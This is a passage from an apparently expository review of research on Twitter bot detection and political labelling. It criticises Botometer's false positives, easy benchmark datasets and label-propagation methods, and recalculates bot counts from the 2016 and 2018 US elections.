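Gallwitz and Kreil then took every 2,500th account from their list of 270,572 supposed bots. They examined the posts, timing and replies of these 109 accounts and the apps used to send their tweets, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

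The second list came from Adam Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines and shared the accounts they had counted as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of these accounts, 11 of which no longer existed. The other 121 included paediatricians, medical researchers and an agricultural newspaper. Five were automated, including a feed of Dutch research jobs, but none of the five campaigned against vaccines. At least two people were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal that contained the word "vaccinations" but was seeking a blood donor for a sick dog.

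Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies of the COVID-19 pandemic whose researchers had checked Botometer's results by hand. The four checks together found six automated accounts among 327 that Botometer had flagged:

| Accounts | Flagged accounts checked | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Users tweeting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Users tweeting about masks | 29 | 0 |
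| Users tweeting about COVID-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 |

This is strong evidence that most of the "bots" in these samples were people, though it doesn't rule out bots entirely. Finding none in a sample of 109 is compatible with a true share of up to nearly 3 percent, or about 7,300 of the accounts on the German list. The 11 deleted accounts may also have been more likely than the rest to be bots. Even if all of them were, only 16 of the 132 sampled accounts, or 12 percent, would have been automated.

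Hand checks also miss bots that imitate people well enough. None of the four samples consisted of accounts tweeting about an American election. Precision may have been higher in such a sample, because operators had more reason to use political bots there.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that studies based on Botometer had "just investigated false positives and artifacts of this approach". This fits their own samples well, but they extend it to many studies whose accounts they never inspected. They also say they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, which is hard to reconcile with the bots that smeared Chris Coons in 2010 while posing as independent people.

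### High scores on easy test data

The reported accuracy of published detectors is often above 95 percent, which seems to contradict these results. Hays and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the test data. They examined 11 benchmark datasets, which are collections of labelled accounts that researchers use to compare detectors. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, a decision tree that used at most four yes-or-no questions about an account.

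On most of the datasets, the simple trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy. For one popular dataset, checking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" classified 98 percent of the accounts correctly. The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all tweeted about earthquakes. In another dataset, checking only whether an account had Twitter's verified badge gave 82 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent for the best detector.

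A question about earthquakes is obviously useless for finding bots in an election. A complex detector can learn a similarly accidental pattern without anyone noticing, because its rules are too complicated to read.

Hays and colleagues then trained larger classifiers on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one. They averaged the share of bots and the share of humans that each classifier got right, so guessing would score 50 percent. On six of the ten datasets tested this way, the classifiers scored between 52 and 57 percent. They scored much higher on three others, including one about the 2018 US midterms, but those three shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

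The tests that trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another used only basic counts, such as followers and tweets. Botometer used far more information, so these tests do not measure Botometer's error rate. But its developers also found that classifiers trained on one dataset often did badly on another (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023, in *Social Bots*). They advise researchers who need high accuracy to label accounts from the debate they are studying and train a new classifier on those.

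### Which criticisms survive the replies

Botometer's developers, Yang and colleagues, report in *Botometer 101* that version 4 is nearly perfect on accounts like those in its training data, but warn that it is less reliable for inactive accounts, unfamiliar behaviour and languages other than English. They also object to critics who pick small groups of accounts with high error rates and then argue that no detector works or that social bots do not exist.

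Cresci and colleagues, two of whom helped develop Botometer, make a similar objection in more detail. They argue that public figures, whose staff often run their accounts, do not represent ordinary users. This is a fair objection to the results for politicians and laureates, but it does not answer the hand checks of party followers and people tweeting about vaccines, most of whom were not public figures.

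They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of using a narrower definition of a bot than the detector does, for example by treating accounts as human when they automatically repost from other apps. The definition affects the result only slightly here. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts among the German party followers that had posted through Facebook, Instagram or a mobile game. If all eight counted as bots, precision would rise from zero to about 7 percent.

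To show that the datasets were too easy, Hays and colleagues compared decision trees fitted to a single dataset with detectors meant for general use. Cresci and colleagues call this comparison unfair, but their objection does not undermine the finding, because Hays and colleagues explicitly did not recommend the trees as detectors. Cresci and colleagues also argue that some bias is unavoidable, since bots in the same botnet share peculiarities and nobody can sample botnets that remain hidden. This explains why the datasets are poor, but it is also a reason to distrust the accuracy figures based on them.

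Cresci and colleagues have a stronger argument about the limits of the criticism. Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labelled accounts, and Gallwitz and Kreil tested only Botometer, so neither study settles how well researchers can find groups of accounts that act together. Cresci and colleagues point to cases in which platforms removed malicious bots, either after researchers identified them or independently. A method that exposes particular botnets may still be unable to estimate the total number of bots.

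Gallwitz and Kreil's theoretical argument that bot counts are circular is also partly right. They argue that choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. This is true of a raw count of flagged accounts, but a researcher who measures both error rates on a representative sample can use the formula above to estimate the true share of bots without assuming it first.

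Few researchers seem to have done this, and their cut-offs vary widely. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who share fake news on Twitter, cites published cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.76. In that study, all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 were checked by hand and kept in the sample because of the risk of false positives. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) uses 0.65, a deliberately cautious cut-off that flags fewer people but misses some bots.

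The choice of cut-off can even reverse a comparison. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer showed this by comparing tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple shares. At a cut-off of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but at 0.7 the opposite was true. The same could happen to a comparison of left and right.

The developers recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups instead of using one cut-off. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against judging how common bots are this way, because they found that samples with the same share of bots could have quite different distributions. Their objection seems right for political comparisons, where scores could differ simply because the people on each side use Twitter differently.

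### What to ask of a bot count

A reader doesn't need to rerun a detector to judge a bot count, but the researchers should have provided the following:

1. A definition of a bot, including whether partial automation counts, and a written rule for labelling accounts by hand. At least two people should apply the rule independently, without seeing the bot scores.
2. A hand check of random samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts from the debate in question. Checking only flagged accounts gives the precision but cannot show how many bots the detector missed.
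3. A bot share corrected for both error rates, with a range that reflects the uncertainty in them.
4. Separate error rates for each political side, if the study compares sides. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 8 and 12 percent, researchers would need to check roughly 900 human accounts on each side.
5. Results at several cut-offs, with the version of the detector and the dates of the scores. If the side with more bots changes with the cut-off, the study has not established which side has more.
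6. The list of accounts, or access to it for other researchers where privacy rules prevent publication. Gallwitz and Kreil could check the vaccine study only because Dunn and colleagues shared theirs.

When accounts may use language models, people checking a detector's results by hand should also compare the accounts with one another, as with the fox8 bots. If they label each profile separately, they could mistake bots the detector missed for humans and count those errors as correct classifications.

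## Sorting bots into left-leaning and right-leaning

Once researchers have a list of likely bots, they label each one by its lean, the political side its posts support. They infer this from the hashtags the account uses, the news sites it links to, the accounts it retweets or follows, or the wording of its posts. Errors in detection carry over into this step. If most of the "bots" on a list are really people, the labels mostly measure the politics of people.

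### Hashtags

Kollanyi and colleagues labelled individual tweets rather than accounts. They divided their 47 hashtags from the 2016 election into 20 pro-Trump tags, such as #MAGA ("Make America Great Again"), 20 pro-Clinton tags, such as #ImWithHer, and seven neutral ones. A tweet with tags from only one list got that list's label, and a tweet with tags from several lists went into a mixed category. This method doesn't require a single label for an account that uses tags from several lists, but it does not show how many accounts supported each candidate.

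Some of the hashtags are poor evidence of support. #Trump counted as pro-Trump, and #Hillary and #factcheck as pro-Clinton, but a candidate's critics also use the candidate's name. Kollanyi and colleagues excluded mentions of the candidates' usernames from this analysis because mentions reveal little about a user's sympathies, and the same objection applies to a hashtag that is only a name. They did not report checking the labels by hand.

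In their study of the 2016 campaign, Bessi and Ferrara compared each account's ten most-used hashtags with five pro-Trump and four pro-Clinton tags, and assigned the account to the side with the majority. They presumably meant a majority of the listed tags that appeared among the ten, since neither side had the six tags needed for a majority of all ten. They considered the rule strict, and it assigned a side to only about a third of the bots they had found.

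Even so, the rule probably put some accounts on the wrong side. The pro-Clinton list included #hillary and #hillaryclinton, and the accounts labelled as Clinton supporters directed most of their negative tweets at Clinton. Opponents using her name as a hashtag would produce this pattern, though some of the accounts may have belonged to unhappy Democrats, and the program that scored the tweets' tone made mistakes. One bot on the Trump side tweeted "#Hillary can't walk down the stairs by herself". If it had used no pro-Trump hashtags, the rule could have labelled it a Clinton supporter.

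People also deliberately post in their opponents' hashtags. In Kollanyi and colleagues' sample, 1.2 million tweets combined pro-Trump and pro-Clinton hashtags. The researchers concluded that pro-Trump campaigners had "strategically colonized" pro-Clinton hashtags. They may be right, but the hashtags alone aren't enough evidence, because a Clinton supporter who wanted to annoy Trump's followers could also have put #MAGA and #ImWithHer in one tweet.

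### News links and label propagation

Luceri and colleagues used news links to label accounts in the 2018 midterm elections:

1. They took ratings of news outlets from two organisations, AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check. Counting centre-left outlets as liberal and centre-right ones as conservative gave them 641 liberal and 398 conservative outlets.
2. Most links on Twitter were shortened, which hid the outlet's address. They recovered the full addresses of the 5,000 most popular links, which made up just over a third of all the links in their data.
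3. They labelled an account liberal if more of its tweets linked to liberal outlets than to conservative ones, and conservative if the reverse was true. They dropped ties. This produced 38,920 labelled accounts, about 4 percent of the total.
4. They used these accounts as seeds, or starting points, and spread their labels to other accounts through the network of retweets.

The last step is label propagation, which Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman (2018) used to study the 2016 election in *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation*. In their version, each account takes the most common label among the accounts it shares retweets with, and frequent retweeting gives a connection more weight. The seeds keep their original labels. The program repeats the process until no label changes.

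Suppose a network has six accounts. A is a liberal seed and B is a conservative one. There have been six retweets between A and C, four between C and D, two between B and D, and one between D and E. F has no retweets in either direction. If all the accounts update at the same time, the labels develop as follows:

| Round | A (seed) | B (seed) | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Liberal | Conservative | None | None | None | None |
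| 1 | Liberal | Conservative | Liberal | Conservative | None | None |
| 2 | Liberal | Conservative | Liberal | Liberal | Conservative | None |
| 3 | Liberal | Conservative | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | None |

In round 1, B is the only labelled account connected to D, so D becomes conservative. By round 2, C also has a label, and its four retweets with D outweigh B's two, so D switches to liberal. E is connected only to D, so it gets D's label one round later. A fourth round changes nothing, so the process stops. E becomes liberal because of a single retweet, yet it counts as much in the totals as A, whose label comes from its own news links.

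F never gets a label. Luceri and colleagues likewise could not label 37 percent of their bots. The difference between the numbers of liberal and conservative bots was less than half the number of unlabelled bots, so labelling the rest could in principle have changed which side had more bots.

To test the method, Luceri and colleagues hid the labels of a fifth of the seeds, spread labels from the rest, and checked whether this restored the hidden labels, repeating the test for each fifth. Precision and recall were both about 0.89, so the method restored roughly nine labels in ten. In the same kind of test, Badawy and colleagues got 0.91 using seeds that shared strongly partisan outlets such as the Huffington Post and Breitbart, and 0.93 for accounts that listed one of these outlets' addresses in their profiles.

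These results are good, but they measure how well retweets predict an account's news links, not its politics. Every account tested had shared partisan news, and such accounts are probably easier to label than those that never do. Luceri and colleagues reasonably reply that their lists included centre-left and centre-right outlets, which are harder to separate. Neither team reported accuracy for bots alone.

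Even if labeling errors are equally common on both sides, they make the two groups look closer in size than they are. If 11 percent of the bots on each side were mislabeled, 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning bots would be counted as 189 and 111.

A biased list of outlets would skew the classification of accounts towards one side. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, applied the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 election. They count CNN as left-leaning, so a person who retweets CNN headlines without any political purpose would also count as left-leaning. So would someone who quotes a CNN story to mock it, although Li and colleagues found that openly hostile quotes were rare.

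Li and colleagues' study also shows that few posts can be labeled by their news links. Scoring by news links covered 61 percent of retweets that linked to an outside website but only 1.5 percent of those with no link. A parallel system based on politicians' accounts covered 59 percent of the retweets without links but under 5 percent of those with outside links. Two studies of the same election that used different systems could therefore measure lean from almost entirely different posts.

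The labels were also much less stable on the right. Li and colleagues compared accounts across consecutive periods of two or three months. On average, 76 percent of left-leaning accounts stayed in that category from one period to the next, compared with 30 percent of right-leaning accounts. Many right-leaning accounts moved further right, but 21 percent moved to the left-hand side of the scale. Many of these had probably shared only a few links, so one or two more could change their average. This is more likely than a fifth of right-leaning users changing their politics within a few months.

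### Liberal bots that used #MAGA

Luceri and colleagues ranked the hashtags used most in 2018 by bots labelled liberal, leaving out some general tags. Trump's slogan, #MAGA, came first, and #TrumpTrain was also in the top 20. *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (Deb and Badaway, 2019), a companion paper on the same tweets, kept more of the general tags, and #BlueWave and #VoteBlue ranked above #MAGA in its list. Still, the Oxford team's 2016 lists would count a tweet as pro-Trump if #MAGA was its only listed tag, so a hashtag rule could reverse the label of many of these bots.

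It isn't clear which label would be right. The bots may have used #MAGA to attack Trump where his supporters would see it. But some may have been conservative bots that label propagation misclassified as liberal. Even a small number of these could have affected the list, because conservative bots tweeted about twice as often as liberal ones. If a tenth of the "liberal" bots were really conservative and tweeted at the conservative rate, they would have posted about a fifth of the group's tweets. Reading a few hundred of the #MAGA tweets would probably settle the question, but neither paper reports doing this.

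Retweet-based labels create another problem when researchers use them to study retweeting. Luceri and colleagues found that about 95 percent of conservative bots' retweets were of other conservative accounts, and about 93 percent of liberal bots' retweets were of liberal ones. This is to be expected, since label propagation classifies an account as liberal when the account exchanges most of its retweets with liberals.

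The finding is only partly circular, though. The method requires just a majority, so figures above 90 percent suggest two separate camps. The test with hidden seeds is better evidence because the seeds' labels came from news links, but it is still not fully independent. Retweeting a post with a link probably counted as sharing the link, so a single retweet could both connect two accounts and help give them the same label.

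### Text classifiers and bots in Russia

A text classifier learns each side's vocabulary from accounts that people have labelled by hand. In *For Whom the Bot Tolls*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to classify Russian bots as pro-Kremlin, anti-Kremlin or neutral. The same researchers used four categories in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network that studies Russia and its neighbours (Bonneau, Sanovich and colleagues, 2019). They separated bots that opposed the Kremlin on a broad range of subjects from "pro-Kyiv" bots, which criticised only its involvement in Crimea and eastern Ukraine.

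For the PONARS Eurasia memo, the team hired Russian-speaking social science students to label almost 2,000 bots. At least five students read each account, and the researchers kept only accounts on which agreement was high. The classifier then used more than 30,000 features, including common words, word pairs, hashtags and the addresses of linked websites. About 120,000 bots had posted enough to be worth labelling:

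| Orientation | Bots | Share of their tweets that were retweets |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55,730 | 7% |
| Pro-Kremlin | 32,479 | 66% |
| Pro-opposition | 20,881 | 73% |
| Pro-Kyiv | 10,993 | 71% |

Only 27 percent of these bots were pro-Kremlin, although news coverage at the time concentrated on "Putin's bots". Stukal and colleagues warn that researchers who skip the labelling step may assign political motives to neutral bots, or even put bots on the wrong side of a conflict.

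The method's main advantage is its neutral category. Many neutral bots simply posted news headlines. With only two categories, label propagation could label such a bot pro-Kremlin just because pro-Kremlin accounts retweeted it.

One weakness is that the classifier was trained on accounts the students agreed on, so its training data included few ambiguous ones. Another is that more than 300,000 of the 450,000 suspected bots had posted too little to be included, and their politics may have differed from those of the bots that were.

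The researchers also found that political bots mostly retweeted sources on their own side. Pro-opposition bots, for example, mostly retweeted the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and an account that posted political jokes. This supports the labels, but less than it seems to, because around 70 percent of these bots' tweets were retweets and the classifier was therefore probably using Navalny's words to label them.

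### Whom an account follows

People tend to follow politicians they agree with, so a list of follows can also indicate a political position. A common model places accounts and politicians on a line from left to right, and makes a follow less likely the further apart they are:

P(account *i* follows politician *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aⱼ + bᵢ − d²))

Here *d* is the distance between the account and the politician, *aⱼ* adjusts for the politician's popularity, and *bᵢ* adjusts for how many politicians the account follows. A program searches for the positions that best explain who follows whom. An account that follows five Republican senators and no Democrats would be placed on the right even if it never posted.

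The model's assumption is less likely to hold for bots. A bot may follow thousands of strangers in the hope that they will follow it back, and its position would then depend on which strangers it targeted.

Follow lists were also slow to collect. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), a study of the 2022 midterms, reports that Twitter's limits made it impractical to download complete lists for every account in the data. The researchers instead scored many accounts by which influential users they had retweeted. This method has the same circularity problem as label propagation.

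### Language models as judges

A language model can classify a post's politics without being trained on labelled accounts. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) used the majority answer from several models to classify the political stance of video transcripts. On a sample of 500, the majority answer matched that of three political science students 96.5 percent of the time on one question and 97 percent on another.

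Inferring the author's party is harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o on users of Debate.org who had stated their party and on Reddit users active in partisan communities. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall; guessing would score about 0.5.

| What the model used | Debate.org | Reddit |
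|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A user's non-political texts, combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts, combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

The combined scores used only the texts the model was most confident about. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but no model can find a party preference in a comment that contains no trace of one. The TikTok test is more relevant to labelling bots, because a bot's lean depends on what it posts, not on what its operator privately thinks.

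Short replies and quotations may be harder to judge than video transcripts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested a model that judged whether machine-written responses supported or opposed politicians' posts. The model judged 31 of 35 direct responses correctly, and 28 of 35 responses that quoted the original post. The sample is too small to show that quotations are harder to judge, since 28 out of 35 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 64 to 90 percent.

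The choice of model can also affect the measured balance between left and right. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5 percent of which opposed it. One model found opposition in 28 percent of the tweets and the other two in 44 percent, because all three labelled too many tweets neutral. Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. A researcher who used these models and treated opposition to abortion as a sign of a right-leaning account could miss many right-leaning accounts.

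Kotte also found that a model can get the total right while mislabeling many individual tweets. On a separate task, one model correctly estimated that exactly 43 percent of tweets were hate speech. But it had missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the others, and the two errors cancelled out. Similarly, a count of left- and right-leaning bots could be accurate even if many of the individual labels were wrong.

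The country where a model was developed may matter too. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) used an American model for American posts because earlier work had found that a model's answers vary with the political culture in which it was developed.

Researchers now also use language models to classify posts written by other language models. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) sorted 168,591 political posts by language-model agents into liberal, conservative and moderate. The automated labels produced no majority for 5,488 posts, about 3 percent, so two graduate students classified those. The agreement on the rest is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

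### Comparing the labels with polls and votes

Deb and Badaway labeled Twitter users by the same method as Luceri and colleagues and compared the results with a Gallup survey of 180,106 Americans. They labeled 73 percent of Twitter users liberal and 27 percent conservative. In the survey, 45 percent of people leaned Democratic and 38 percent Republican, or 54 to 46 percent counting only those two groups.

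The difference appeared in every state. In Alabama, Gallup found a Republican advantage of 15 points, while the Twitter labels showed a liberal advantage of 11, a shift of 26 points. In other states the shift ranged from a few points to more than 60.

Deb and Badaway could not determine the cause. Twitter's users may have been further left than the country, or the method may have labelled too many of them liberal. Gallup also measured party preference, which is different from preferring liberal news sites. Asking a sample of labelled users which party they supported would help distinguish between these explanations.

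The test with hidden seeds could not have revealed this problem because it compared the labels with news links classified by the same list of outlets. Any bias in the list would have affected both. An accuracy of 0.89 in that test therefore does not rule out a large error in the overall balance.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their labels with the 2020 results. A state's ratio of left- to right-leaning accounts had a correlation of 0.84 with Biden's margin over Trump, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the ratio that best separated Biden's states from Trump's was 2.88 left-leaning accounts for every right-leaning one. All 25 Trump states fell below that ratio, as did four of Biden's 25. The ranking of the states is impressive given that Li and colleagues could locate only a small subset of users.

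These labels therefore seem better for comparing places than for establishing which side is larger. A state with twice as many left-leaning as right-leaning accounts by Li and colleagues' measure would probably have voted for Trump. Likewise, finding more left-leaning than right-leaning bots means little unless the researcher also reports the ratio among human accounts in the same data. Researchers can't check the bots' labels against polls or election results, so they have to read a sample of the bots' posts.

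### Parties that don't fit two labels

People's ideology can differ from that of the candidate they support, even in the United States. Many Republicans who opposed Trump in 2016 used #NeverTrump. Their tweets would count as pro-Clinton under the Oxford team's lists, while the news links they shared might get them classified as conservative. Both labels could be reasonable, but comparing a study of candidate support with a study of ideology would put the same people on opposite sides.

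The problem is worse where there are more parties or where an issue divides them internally. The Brexit referendum split the voters of both main British parties, so a left or right label would be a poor guide to how someone voted. In Germany, label propagation with two labels would force the supporters of seven parties into two groups. Using a separate label for each party would require enough seeds for every party, and small parties may have few news outlets of their own. In Russia, a single anti-Kremlin label would combine domestic opponents of the government with accounts that objected only to its actions in Ukraine.

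### Political content and the operator's aims

An account can post political content for non-political reasons. In November 2025, X began to show the country from which each account appeared to operate. In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States but that X placed elsewhere. They compared these with 4,100 accounts whose claimed locations matched X's information.

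Before the change, the accounts that X placed abroad did not differ significantly from the other group in how much left- or right-leaning content they posted. They posted more scams and more about cryptocurrency, and Chuai and colleagues suggest that some may have used partisan posts to build an audience for fraud. The researchers did not test whether the accounts were bots, and some owners may have moved abroad or used software to hide their location. But an operator seeking customers has a reason to support whichever side attracts them, and some operators have run accounts on both sides.

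None of the labelling methods can distinguish bot operators who believe what their bots post from those who don't. Woolley traced one sincere operator, a retired software developer whose bots posted conservative messages. If a scammer had copied those messages to attract buyers for a worthless cryptocurrency, every method would have labelled the scammer's posts right-leaning too.

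## How many bots leaned each way in the elections studied

Researchers can compare the two sides' bots by number of accounts, by share of each side's supporters, or by number of posts. The three comparisons can disagree, because they are related by a multiplication:

automated posts for a side = accounts on that side × share that are bots × average posts per bot

A side with more supporters on Twitter can have more bots than its opponent even if bots make up a smaller share of its accounts. The side with fewer bots can still send more automated posts if its bots post more often.

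### The 5:1 ratio from 2016

The Oxford project's best-known figure is that highly automated accounts sent five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one around Election Day in 2016. This is a ratio of tweets, not accounts. Kollanyi and colleagues found 4,160 highly automated accounts but did not divide them by candidate, so the two sides could have had equal numbers if the pro-Trump accounts posted five times as often.

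Two smaller differences multiply to produce the ratio. About 10.4 million tweets carried only pro-Trump hashtags and 3.6 million carried only pro-Clinton ones, which is 2.9 times as many. Highly automated accounts sent 22.9 percent of the pro-Trump tweets and 13.6 percent of the pro-Clinton tweets, so the automated share was 1.7 times as high:

2.9 × 1.7 ≈ 4.9

If the same share of each camp's tweets had been automated, there would still have been 2.9 automated pro-Trump tweets for every automated pro-Clinton one. More than half of the imbalance therefore comes from the greater overall volume of pro-Trump tweets. Automated accounts explain only a little of that difference in volume, since the other accounts also sent 2.6 pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one.

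The 50-a-day rule can label very active people as automated, so Trump's keenest supporters could also have raised the pro-Trump "automated" share by tweeting more than Clinton's.

The ratio also leaves out tweets that used both sides' hashtags. Kollanyi and colleagues report that 81.9 percent of all highly automated tweets had at least one pro-Trump hashtag, and their figures imply that about 24 percent had at least one pro-Clinton hashtag. These shares give a ratio of 3.4 to 1.

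Kollanyi and colleagues wrote that the gap widened from 4:1 at the first debate to 5:1 by Election Day, but it did not widen steadily. The ratio was 4.4 at the first debate, 4.2 at the second, 6.9 at the third and 4.9 at the election. The samples also differed, since each debate sample covered four days and the election sample nine, and the number of tracked hashtags went from 52 to 66, then 72, then 47.

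The fall after the third debate had little to do with bots. Pro-Clinton hashtags grew from 10.4 to 19.1 percent of the tweets, and pro-Trump ones from 46.7 to 55.1 percent. Pro-Trump volume therefore fell from about 4.5 times pro-Clinton volume to 2.9 times. The difference in automation grew slightly, from about 1.5 times to 1.7 times.

A few accounts could have changed the ratio noticeably. The 20 most active accounts, most of them bots or highly automated, sent more than 234,000 tweets in the nine days, equal to nearly half the total number of highly automated pro-Clinton tweets.

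### How 7,183 likely bots became 400,000

Bessi and Ferrara studied the same campaign and estimated that there were 400,000 bots, another widely quoted number. They searched Twitter every ten seconds for 23 election terms during three periods between 16 September and 21 October 2016, and collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts.

Twitter's limits made it impossible to run the Indiana group's detector on every account, so it was run only on the 50,000 that had tweeted most. These were about 2 percent of the accounts but had sent 60 percent of the tweets. The detector gave 7,183 of them a bot score above 0.5 and classed 40,163 as human. The other 2,654 were left unclassified because their scores were too close to the cut-off or the accounts no longer existed.

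About 14 percent of the accounts tested were likely bots, or 15 percent excluding the undecided accounts. Bessi and Ferrara applied this share to all 2.8 million accounts and concluded that there were at least 400,000 bots. The 7,183 likely bots had sent 2.3 million tweets. Scaling this up to the whole collection, Bessi and Ferrara estimated that bots had sent 3.8 million tweets, or nearly 19 percent of the total.

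Both steps assume that bots were as common among the quiet accounts as among the 50,000 busiest, which were the only ones tested. The tested accounts averaged about 250 tweets each and the untested ones about three. Bessi and Ferrara argued that the sample was large enough to support the assumption, but its size doesn't help if the tested accounts differ from the rest.

The estimate also implies that about 393,000 of the 400,000 bots were untested accounts that together sent only 1.5 million tweets, or fewer than four each. The likely bots that the detector found averaged 324 tweets each. Some bots may post that rarely, since some operators keep accounts in reserve, but nothing in the study shows that there were hundreds of thousands of them.

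The total number of bots depends almost entirely on how many of the untested accounts were bots. The total would be about 34,000 if 1 percent of them were, about 144,000 if 5 percent were, and about 690,000 if 25 percent were.

Later studies that scored nearly all their accounts don't settle whether 400,000 is too high or too low. In Luceri and colleagues' 2018 midterm data, likely bots were 21.1 percent of accounts but sent 30.6 percent of tweets. They therefore tweeted more than people on average and were probably rarer among less active accounts, which would make 400,000 too high. But in a study of Spain's 2019 election, likely bots tweeted less than people did.

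Testing 1,000 randomly chosen accounts would have avoided the problem. It would have estimated the share of accounts that the detector flags to within about two percentage points, although the detector would still have mistaken some people for bots.

The estimate for tweets is much firmer because Bessi and Ferrara had scored the accounts that posted 60 percent of them. Even if every untested account were human, likely bots would have posted at least 11 percent of the tweets, assuming the detector was right about the 7,183 likely bots.

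### Trump's bots and Clinton's bots

Bessi and Ferrara used hashtags to label 17,202 accounts as Trump supporters, including 1,867 bots, and 7,112 as Clinton supporters, including 590 bots.

Trump had 3.2 times as many bot accounts as his opponent, mostly because he had 2.4 times as many labelled supporters. The bot shares were much closer, at 10.9 percent of his labelled supporters and 8.3 percent of hers.

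The difference in shares is too large to be chance, but a detector could have produced it by wrongly flagging Trump's supporters slightly more often than Clinton's.

Bessi and Ferrara agreed with the Oxford team on which candidate had more automated support, but the two groups differed on bot activity around the debates. Bessi and Ferrara found that people's tweets surged after the first presidential debate and the vice-presidential debate, while bots' tweets rose less. The Oxford team found that the automated share was highest around the presidential debates, at up to 27.2 percent, compared with 17.9 percent around the election.

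The detection rules may explain this. An excited viewer who sent 200 tweets over the four days around a debate would have counted as highly automated under the Oxford rule. Bessi and Ferrara's detector used many other features, so a burst of tweeting would not necessarily have changed how the account was classified.

### Accounts that retweeted Russian trolls

In two studies, Ferrara's group looked only at accounts that had retweeted the IRA's trolls in 2016. The group used the same bot detector and cut-off in both, and similar methods for labelling lean, but found very different ratios of conservative to liberal bots.

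In the first study, Badawy and colleagues searched for election hashtags and keywords and obtained bot scores for 34,160 accounts that had retweeted the trolls. Among the accounts they could label by political lean, 2,018 conservative accounts and 75 liberal ones were likely bots, a ratio of 27 to 1. But the sample had 22 times as many conservative accounts as liberal ones, and likely bots made up 6.2 percent of the conservatives and about 5 percent of the liberals. They sent a slightly larger share of the liberal accounts' tweets (8.3 percent) than of the conservative accounts' tweets (8.0 percent).

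In the second study, *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign*, Badawy, Addawood and colleagues (2018) bought data covering all of 2016 and did not limit it to election terms. Among accounts that retweeted the trolls, liberal ones now outnumbered conservative ones, 446,979 to 273,546. The researchers tried to score a random sample of 200,000 accounts for bot likelihood and succeeded with 115,396. Of these, 4,896 conservative accounts and 3,528 liberal ones were likely bots, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1.

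The change probably came mainly from which tweets each study collected. Trolls posing as liberals wrote mostly about the police and shootings, so a search for election hashtags missed nearly everything they posted. The first study contained 44 original tweets by liberal trolls, while the second contained almost 300,000. Only the second study included people who had retweeted those posts.

In the second study, bots still made up a larger share of conservative accounts (10.7 percent) than of liberal accounts (5.2 percent). The conservative bots also sent seven times as many tweets as the liberal bots. These shares are less certain than the large sample suggests, because the researchers could not get scores for 42 percent of the accounts they selected. If Twitter had suspended many of those accounts, they probably included more bots than the rest.

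Neither study can show how many bots supported each side in the election as a whole, because both included only accounts that had retweeted at least one Russian troll. A bot that retweeted only Trump or Clinton would not have counted.

### The 2018 midterms

Luceri and colleagues collected about 2.6 million tweets between 6 October and 19 November 2018. Their results give a different winner depending on the measure:

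- Liberals had more bots, 82,118 compared with 49,488.
- Conservatives had a higher share of bots. Likely bots were 28.7 percent of the labelled conservative accounts and 17.5 percent of the liberal ones.
- Conservative bots sent more tweets, 364,727 compared with 288,659, because they averaged 7.4 tweets each and liberal bots 3.5.

The study found more liberal bots than conservative ones, but the conservative bots were more active overall. Bots also sent 43 percent of all tweets from accounts labelled conservative and 23 percent of those from accounts labelled liberal.

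Roughly 35,000 accounts had no bot scores. Luceri and colleagues labelled 45 percent of them liberal and 18 percent conservative. Even if all of these accounts were bots, there would still be more liberal bots than conservative ones, and bots would still make up a larger share of conservative accounts (about 31 percent) than of liberal accounts (about 20 percent).

False positives are a more serious problem because the study used a low cut-off. They could explain the whole difference in shares only if the detector wrongly flagged conservative people as bots considerably more often than liberal people. This is possible, but the bias would have to be much larger than in Bessi and Ferrara's sample.

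All four studies from Ferrara's group found a higher share of bots among conservatives or Trump supporters, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. This is some evidence of a real difference, but less than four independent studies would provide, because all four used versions of the same detector. An error that affected conservatives more would have appeared in every study.

### Links to liberal and conservative news sites

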